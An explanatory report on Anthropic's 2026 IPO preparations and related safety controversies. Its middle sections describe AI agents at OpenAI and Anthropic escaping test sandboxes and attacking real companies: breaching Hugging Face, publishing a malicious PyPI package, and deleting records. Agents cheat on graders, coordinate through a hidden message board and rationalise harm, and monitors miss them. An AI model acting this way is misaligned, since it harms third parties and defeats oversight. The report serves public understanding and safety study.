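# Safety controversies during Anthropic's preparations to go public, September 2026

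## Before July 2026: Anthropic's safety promises and its plan to list

In September 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude family of AI models, was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public. Investors expected it to be one of the largest in history. A series of safety controversies arose around the same time. AI systems from Anthropic and its rival OpenAI had broken into outside companies' computers during testing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the race to build more powerful systems, and news came out that Anthropic had a biology laboratory. On 14 September the news site Axios reported that the uproar would not slow the offering. On 26 October Anthropic published its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, and its application to list the shares on the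 Nasdaq exchange.

Press reports covered the listing and the safety warnings together. Judging whether the two were closely related requires knowing what Anthropic had promised by early summer, who could enforce those promises, and how much money was at stake.

### Why Anthropic builds what it calls dangerous

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021, according to Techzine. Anthropic is a frontier lab, one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models. It lists national security risks, large-scale economic disruption and "fundamental threats to humanity" among the technology's possible effects, alongside enormous benefits to health and safety.

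Anthropic gives two reasons for building such systems anyway. First, useful safety research requires frontier models, and commercial success pays for them. Second, a lab with enough influence in the market can start what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which competitors copy one another's safeguards. Coxon later put the reasoning more bluntly, saying that staff believe no rival will act as responsibly as they will, so they had better get there first (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In either version, falling behind is a safety problem, and nearly everything Anthropic decided in 2026 rested on that premise.

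The dangers mostly concern agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent that goes wrong can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot can only give a bad answer. Self-improving AI would do the research that produces more capable AI, with little human work. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that a small flaw in one model's goals could grow as that model builds its successor, and that people would do less and less of the checking.

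### Who controls the board

In an ordinary corporation, stockholders elect the directors, and only stockholders can remove or sue them. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal status protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but it gives the public no way to make them do so. Anthropic pointed out this gap when it explained why it had added a second mechanism, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

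The Trust has five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. It holds a special class of stock that carries no claim on profits but lets the trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Its share of the board seats grew in stages. In spring 2026 the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave the Trust's appointees a majority on the seven-member board.

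Anthropic describes the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The check is indirect because the trustees choose directors and then leave them to run the company. Anthropic said from the start that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises over time. Before the prospectus came out, PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, listed the Trust's future status among the open questions for investors. In the prospectus, Anthropic kept the Trust and added a founders' share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

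### How an IPO works, and what a company may say meanwhile

A company that wants to list in the United States first sends a draft registration statement, Form S-1, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. If it files confidentially, SEC staff can review the draft and ask for changes before competitors and the public see it. Meanwhile, the company briefs the banks' analysts, who will have to estimate its value. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will reportedly list days before the US midterm elections*, firms usually wait a few weeks after those meetings before publishing the prospectus.

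The prospectus is the main part of the S-1. It describes the company's business, its finances, who controls it, and its risk factors, which are the dangers to the business or its investors that the company must legally disclose. Early versions leave out the price. Anthropic's, which it filed publicly on 26 October, had blanks for the number of shares and the price range, and a notice that no sale could take place until the registration took effect. Executives then present the company to large investors in a round of meetings called the roadshow, and the banks collect orders. The company and its banks use those orders to set a price, and trading begins on the exchange, usually the next day.

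SEC staff check whether a company has disclosed what the rules require, but their review is not an endorsement. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus carries the standard warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document.

During this process, the Securities Act of 1933 restricts what the company may say. It may sound out large investors in private, but it may not promote the shares to the public before the prospectus is out. Rule 135 allows a bare notice that an offering is planned. Anthropic (2026) used it on 1 June to announce, in two short paragraphs, that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. The company said that the filing gave it "the option to go public", that the timing would depend on market conditions, and that it had not settled the number of shares or the price.

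Ordinary business communication stays legal, and three days later Anthropic published a long paper on the risks of self-improving AI. The rules discourage talk about the offering itself, so Anthropic's silence on that subject through the summer is weak evidence for any conclusion. Most of what the public knew about the timing and the valuation came from unnamed people talking to reporters.

### The money

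Four days before the filing, Anthropic had announced that private investors were putting in $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. By 10 July, according to The Next Web, existing holders were trading shares among themselves at prices that implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion. In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported a predicted valuation of $2 trillion for an October listing, which would beat the record SpaceX had set in June. Fortune (2026) repeated that report and added that Anthropic had not formally set a figure. Of these valuations, only the $965 billion was based on a price at which the company itself had sold shares.

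The listing date was also uncertain. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had described mid-August as possible. By early September, Reuters (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the prospectus would appear in late September, marketing would start in mid-October at the earliest, and the listing would finish days before the US midterm elections on 3 November. Some reports shortened this to a listing in mid-October. The delay was partly because Anthropic wanted a $15 billion credit line in place before it met analysts.

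The valuation reflected very fast growth. Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which projects the current pace of sales over a full year, rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that documents for prospective investors, seen by Bloomberg, put second-quarter revenue above $11.5 billion, compared with $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier. Wang's *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast, sources say* cites two people who said the company projected revenue in that range for 2028. At a valuation of $2 trillion, buyers would be paying roughly ten times that forecast, or more than forty times the May run rate. Wang found that bankers were taking the unusual step of valuing the company on revenue two years out because its current earnings could not support such a price.

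The earnings were thin because computing is expensive. Anthropic expected its first operating profit, $559 million, in the second quarter. According to Analytics Drift, this figure was unaudited and excluded the cost of paying staff in shares. The same article cites SpaceX's prospectus for the price of one contract, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 to use a data centre in Memphis. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, about a third of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Anthropic also had agreements with Amazon, and with Google and Broadcom, for up to ten gigawatts of capacity in total. When Anthropic's prospectus appeared, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future computing and infrastructure leases. Anthropic has to keep growing to meet these commitments, whoever owns its shares.

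### The promise to pause

Anthropic made its best-known safety promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the policy, if a model reached a defined level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help in making biological weapons, Anthropic would have to apply a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic wrote in the original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the abilities arrived before the safeguards were ready.

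Version 3.0, effective on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in the post announcing it:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low. The slower laboratory trials did not show that it was high, and newer models were out before the trials had finished.
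- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety in the United States had barely begun.
- Some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of protection against theft of a model "currently not possible".

These rested on an argument about competition. The new policy says that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). The post does not mention an IPO.

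Anthropic replaced the old structure with a short list of things it would do regardless of competitors, chiefly keeping its existing safeguards, and a longer list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a public roadmap of safety goals, which it called nonbinding, and a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead with them. Anthropic revised the policy three more times that spring. The last of these revisions took effect on 26 May, six days before the company filed to go public.

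The blogger Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that many outsiders who follow the company closely had concluded that it had broken its word, and that some of them had also concluded that no lab's safety commitment was worth anything. The fullest outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, which Williams and Freund wrote for the research organisation GovAI, is more divided. They began with a rather negative view and ended with a more favourable one. They note that the old promise had an escape clause: from its second version onward, the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Keeping the promise would have meant either actually pausing and falling behind, or using the clause, which would have tempted the company to argue that its own model added little to the danger.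 Williams and Freund thought it better to be open about the constraint.

They still had serious reservations. Anthropic had let people believe that the commitment was binding. Other companies might now weaken their own commitments and offer nothing in return. Anthropic would also largely be assessing its own work, since independent third-party review of a Risk Report is required only under narrow conditions.

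The escape clause makes the change smaller than the headlines suggested, but the old policy at least had a written rule that pointed towards stopping. Under the new policy, Anthropic's leadership uses its own judgement to decide whether to go ahead with a model that the company itself considers too risky. If that judgement rests partly on how much danger Anthropic adds to what others are already doing, the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report. Who sits on the board, and who can put pressure on it, therefore mattered more after February than before.

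### Two calls to slow down, two filings

On 4 June, three days after the confidential filing, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and the co-founder Jack Clark. It concerns recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system could design and build its own successor without people. They wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point, but that it could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. They cited company records showing that Claude had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase as of May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. They thought the second figure almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity, and said people were still better at choosing which problems to work on.

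Favaro and Clark wanted the world to have the option of a global pause, though Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported their paper as a call for one. Anthropic expected to slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier did so too and each could verify that the rest had. No means of verifying this existed, and Favaro and Clark observed that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. They wrote that a pause by one lab alone "accomplishes much less" because it would only change who was in front.

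The technologist Jeremy Howard objected, in a thread that Willison (2026) reproduced, that Anthropic was using its own best model for frontier research while urging caution. Howard argued that a lab serious about caution would bar itself from using the model that way and let everyone else have it. The complaint was about consistency; Howard does not favour slowing self-improvement. The proposal would hold back the frontier only if each new leading lab obeyed the same rule, which raises the coordination problem again. But it did identify a step short of a full stop that Anthropic could have taken alone and had not.

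On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when needed. They also listed building an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They considered this compatible with their call for a slowdown mechanism because, in their view, alignment research itself needs that kind of help. By 11 June OpenAI had also filed confidentially for an IPO, and Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, found the tension "hard to miss".

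The timing is weak evidence of whether either company was sincere. Both papers made any slowdown depend on other parties, so each company could publish its warning, release its next model and file to go public without breaking a promise.

### What a listing might do to safety

Stan expected public ownership to put both companies "under pressure to grow even faster". Anthropic's account of corporate law explains how this pressure works. Anthropic wrote that boards are pushed to put stockholders' financial interests first because stockholders elect directors, can remove them and can sue them, and because companies often pay directors in shares. The Trust exists to weaken that push. Axios thought some investors might value the shares lower because of the company's public benefit status.

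Anthropic already had private investors who had paid in tens of billions of dollars, and a board seat reserved for investors, so the claim has to be that public shareholders would add to the existing pressure. It is also unclear which way they would push. Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that the company will have to choose between pursuing its innovation roadmap, perhaps at a loss, and delivering financial results. Shareholders who insisted on results might want less spending on frontier research. Good evidence for the pressure theory would be a safety decision that Anthropic changed, delayed or kept quiet about for the sake of the offering.

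A rival view is that going public makes a lab safer because it has to disclose more. A prospectus includes audited accounts and a list of risks for which the company is legally answerable, while a Risk Report is voluntary and largely self-assessed. This view has some theoretical support in a paper that Clark (2026) described in *Import AI 468* in August. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms in a research race that, as they scale up their technology, raise the chance of a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' earnings. The paper concludes that a coordinated slowdown can hold if the firms have some view of each other's technology and can regard each other as trustworthy and rational.

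Clark's position at Anthropic gives him an interest in the subject. The transparency in the model would require rivals to know how far a lab's unreleased systems had advanced, whereas securities law requires a prospectus to cover what could hurt investors. A prospectus therefore includes a danger to the public only to the extent that it might expose the company to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. The strongest evidence for the disclosure theory would be a safety problem that outsiders first learned of from the filing, or one that Anthropic fixed to avoid having to report it.

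## July to early September 2026: OpenAI's agents breach Hugging Face, and Anthropic reports incidents of its own

On 21 July 2026, about six weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed to go public, OpenAI admitted that AI models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's computers. Hugging Face runs a public platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Anthropic had no part in the breach, but the news led it to search its own test records, and it found that Claude models had also entered real companies' systems. By September, reporters were covering the two labs' troubles as one story.

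### Why labs test hacking with safeguards off

Before a lab releases a model, it needs to know how much damage the model could do so that it can decide which protections to add. A common test of hacking ability is the capture-the-flag exercise. The tester hides a piece of secret information, called the flag, on a target machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it.

Released models come with safeguards such as classifiers, programs that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block help with an attack. If these stayed on during the test, the lab would mostly learn how often the safeguards block the model, and little about the model itself. Labs therefore switch some of them off and rely on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, to contain the model's actions. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) calls this arrangement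 "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

The fullest account of the incident is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August with a longer technical report. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit software flaws. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some tasks may have had no known solution. The agents rarely gave up on these tasks, and some took more risks the longer they worked.

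### The breach

The agents got out of the test environment and onto the open internet. They then looked for the answers to the test, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. On Saturday 11 July they began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and over the weekend they spread through several of its internal systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system" running on an unknown model and said the company had informed law enforcement. Staff first tried to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. They finished the analysis on their own machines with an open-weight model, which anyone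 can download and run.

When Hugging Face published its notice, OpenAI had not yet connected the breach to its own agents. Agents were still active inside OpenAI in the days that followed, and by 19 July they had gained administrator access to a research cluster. A security alert that day led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity, and they began stopping the test runs. The staff linked the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and OpenAI announced it on 21 July.

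Hugging Face found no tampering with the models, datasets and applications it hosts for the public, and verified that its published software was clean, but the breach did damage its internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites the technical report as saying that the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, although OpenAI said no customer data or products were affected. They had also broken into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and used four accounts on other services.

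OpenAI's description of the models changed over the following weeks. OpenAI (2026) at first named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had recently released, and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, the company said the second model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had deactivated and encrypted. In August, OpenAI reported that the prototype had done most of the damage, and that agents running on Sol had repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

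### What OpenAI said went wrong

OpenAI called the agents' conduct "dangerous actions that no human directed". Its staff had asked the models to break into a test target, and Hugging Face was not part of the exercise. The company also had the models' chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem. One agent wrote that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" but kept considering how to reach the goal. Another did not run code on Hugging Face's systems until a different agent posted a go-ahead, which it took as permission. A few refused to take part, and one of them called the others' conduct "clearly unethical".

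The records do not point to any aim beyond the test. Most of the agents had found the correct flag by cheating, in many cases days before they stopped attacking Hugging Face. But some had read the public paper on ExploitGym, and word spread among the agents that the grader would also check how they had got the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so continuing the break-in did not raise their scores. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Redwood also attributed the behaviour to score-seeking and did not see a longer-term scheme.

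OpenAI bears some responsibility for the attack, even though no one ordered it. The company reviewed a training run that had contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly probed the systems around them for ways to cheat, and that the training had sometimes rewarded them for it. Training had also taught some models to work in teams, which OpenAI believes led to the unauthorised cooperation. The agents were acting on these habits in a setting where OpenAI had removed most of the usual restraints. When the company later reran such tests with the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

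OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face:

- In late May an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages on an improvised message board and using the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the message board. The staff on call decided that the test could continue.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. OpenAI then restarted the tests.
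- By 8 July the agents had both the message board and the internet access back.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI staff did not notice the behaviour for weeks. According to the later account, some of them had noticed, but the people who led the response in July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. OpenAI also had a system that reads models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have".

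Only OpenAI faced legal consequences. According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on 24 August.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic began its own review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It searched the records of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July it had found three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. On 9 September it published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which added a fourth.

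The set-up was the same each time. Claude was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. This was false, because a mistake in the configuration had left the connection open, and neither company knew. Nor had anyone told the models which systems were off limits. What they did next varied:

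- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the main public library of software for the Python programming language. To open an account there it needed an email address, and it tried to find money for a phone number in order to get one. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get into its database.
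- **Claude Opus 4.7** could not reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name, and attacked that instead. This happened in four separate runs. In all four the model recognised that the company was real, and in none did it stop for that reason. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.
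- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

The first search missed the January case, which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Its count of four excludes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

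Anthropic judged its models more harshly in the second report than in the first. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had "arguably reasonably" taken what they found for part of the exercise. It based this on the models' chains of thought, which repeatedly referred to a simulation. In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

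Several experiments had changed its mind. Researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and edited the evidence in front of the model to make its surroundings look more real. The model became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of the same evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the history of the run, and those copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This suggests that the model was able to interpret the evidence correctly, but during the run had interpreted it in whatever way let it continue.

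Anthropic named two faults, both of which it had reported as preliminary findings on 31 August. One was biased reasoning, the tendency to interpret evidence to justify the next step. The other was recklessness, which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything, no cooperation between copies of Claude, and no goal beyond the exercise.

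The finding on concealment covers the incidents themselves. Under later questioning, Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. A new system that Anthropic was trying out for reviewing transcripts after the fact judged the Mythos 5 run harmless, because it too accepted the model's talk of a simulation. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen did catch the behaviour.

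Anthropic also tested newer models in a simulated version of the PyPI case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic called the lower rate concerning as well, although the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is uncertain how well this improvement carries over to live systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of the original behaviour.

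So far, these conclusions are Anthropic's own. The company has signed an agreement giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, for an independent investigation.

### How the cases compare

In July Anthropic stressed the differences between its incidents and OpenAI's. OpenAI's models had broken through a barrier, whereas Claude had used access that people had left open. The Claude models had each worked alone, using basic techniques, while OpenAI's agents had shared discoveries across tests meant to be separate. By these measures the OpenAI case was worse, and it also did more damage to a single victim.

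Anthropic also pointed out that it had found its incidents through a proactive review, before the affected organisations noticed anything. It deserves less credit for this than it seems to, because it looked only after a competitor's disclosure, and the incidents had gone undetected for months. Anthropic and Irregular were not checking these runs closely enough, whereas Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents within days. OpenAI's staff misjudged the warnings they received, but Anthropic had no monitoring that would have produced warnings.

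The models' behaviour was more alike than the July comparison suggested. In both companies' tests, models kept working on tasks they could not complete as set, and came up with reasons why a stranger's computers were acceptable targets. Both companies also suspect that their training contributed. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training exercises that earlier models had cheated on or could have cheated on. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes the experiment, adds that by spring 2026 the company was producing training exercises faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, and during that time flagged more than 10% for faults. Development had therefore outpaced safety checks before the company filed to go public.

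Meta and Google had similar incidents. In early August, Meta disclosed that a model under development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Congressman Ted Lieu's website. In September, The Indian Express reported Google's admission that its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems. Since four leading developers were affected, the incidents probably stem more from shared practices, such as running powerful models with weak isolation and little live monitoring, than from any one company's carelessness.

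### The employees' letter

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's admission, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduced the text with 1,224 signatures, and more were still coming in. The signers warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing development if necessary.

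The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of them and said "they don't want a pause", according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the statement played down the danger. Mowshowitz replied that stronger wording would have drawn fewer signatures.

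Anthropic employees were the most heavily represented among the signers. By one count on the evening of 28 July, 546 people from Anthropic had signed, close to 10% of its workforce based on LinkedIn figures, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several co-founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

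Nolan later wrote that the wave of rogue AI incidents had prompted the letter. Anthropic and Meta had not disclosed theirs by then, but OpenAI had reported two. The day before it admitted the Hugging Face breach, it had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The letter mentions neither incident. It makes the same argument that both companies had made in June, that development may need to slow and no company can risk going first. The breach probably made more people willing to sign. Endorsing the letter was easy for the companies, because it committed them to nothing until governments had built a system that did not exist.

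### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July two members of Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a more binding measure, the AI Kill Switch Act. They cited the Hugging Face breach, but had not written the bill in response to it. The posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

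According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would require developers to report serious incidents and to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use those means in response to events such as a system evading shutdown, a loss of control, or conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The law would cover companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from such technology, and generally models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day, and companies could challenge an order in court.

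A legal duty to have a kill switch would have done little in July, because OpenAI was able to stop its agents and did so once its staff understood what was happening. The duty to report incidents might have helped more, if it had forced someone to work out in late May what the first signs meant. The law would cover Anthropic, whose revenue is many times the threshold. The bill had not passed by late November, when Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, wanted it passed before the next Congress began, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

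### The training pauses

Both companies also stopped some of their own work and disclosed this afterwards, OpenAI first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards, and both companies had found the habit of cheating there. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold.

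The breach was one of two reasons for the slowdown. The other was that Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the breach, showed signs of reaching the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all such training and testing for its stronger models. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the monitored work, a substantial amount for a frontier lab already short of computing. TechSpot noted that OpenAI never said when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume.

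On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had paused outside testers' hacking tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It had also paused the riskier reinforcement learning exercises for those models "for several weeks". By then the tests were running again and most of the training had resumed, although some high-risk exercises were awaiting human review or better monitoring. During the pause, the company built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. It now asks outside testers to state clearly what is off limits and to check that a task can be solved before they set it.

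Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position on 19 August that its guardrails prevent the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's own pause lasted several weeks and was mostly over by 31 August, so it must have been under way around 19 August or only just finished. This is the closest the summer's record comes to showing that Anthropic kept quiet about a safety decision while it prepared to list, but the evidence is thin. Axios paraphrased the statement, the two pauses differed in scope, and nothing links the company's reticence to the offering. Anthropic also disclosed the pause itself, about two months before its prospectus came out.

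The pauses covered only one stage of training, and in Anthropic's case only the riskier parts of it, while existing models stayed on sale. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step", but that the field needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify instead of "ad hoc decisions". Gizmodo accused the labs of paying lip service to a coordinated slowdown while they kept training and releasing models.

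Still, each company had paused some of its work alone for a few weeks, although Anthropic had argued in February and June that pausing was of little use unless others did it too. The pauses are compatible with that argument, since a company can stop briefly to repair its own test systems without giving up its competitive position. The episode showed that a lab preparing to go public could halt some of its most valuable work when it judged the danger to be close enough, but neither company has shown that it would accept a pause long enough to let a rival overtake it.

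### How OpenAI's breach came to bear on Anthropic's listing

The models that attacked Hugging Face, the faulty sandbox and the missed warnings were all OpenAI's. The breach mattered to Anthropic's investors mainly because Anthropic then looked for incidents of its own and found that Claude models had entered third parties' systems and, in one case, deleted records. Anthropic's business depends on customers letting Claude act on their systems, and the company now had to consider possible lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers, all of which were matters for the prospectus.

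Regulation was the most immediate of these. Nolan reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Investors could therefore see that the US government was able to take a lab's best product off the market, and that an accident at one company might lead to restrictions on all of them.

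No source reports that the incidents changed the date or price of the listing. The prediction of a $2 trillion valuation appeared in mid-August, about two weeks after Anthropic's first disclosure, and the known reason for the listing's delay was a credit line. The link between the incidents and the listings came largely from the press, including Nolan's article of 2 September, which discussed both companies' pauses alongside their plans for trillion-dollar offerings.

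The companies disclosed these incidents voluntarily, without a securities filing requiring it, which bears on the hope that going public will make a lab more open. Hugging Face published first because it was the victim. OpenAI then identified itself, which led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published its full assessment of its July incidents on 9 September, the same week that Jacob Coxon resigned and cited the summer's incidents as part of the case against the race. In October, before the public prospectus, Anthropic also reported unintended actions by Claude on real websites.

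## 8 to 11 September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

On the evening of Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic that day. (In Fortune, Nolan mistakenly gave the day as Monday.) The first of his seven posts had 169 million views by the morning of 13 September, when the blogger paddo (2026) published *I Agree With Jacob*.

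Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from a very large amount of text. Pretraining research makes models more capable and is separate from alignment research. Coxon had done it for about three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He told Axios he had spent four months at Anthropic, but other accounts give a shorter time. paddo cites the Daily Caller as saying he started in July, and mentions critics who counted six weeks. Four months fits better with Coxon's statement that he was two months short of the six months staff must serve before they own any shares.

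Coxon had joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), which draws on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. He told the *Journal* that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. He was leaving the AI industry.

### What Coxon wrote

Coxon accused both of his former employers of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. He expected AI systems to soon be able to "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources", and saw no sign of progress slowing, according to an Associated Press report published by MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*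 (2026).

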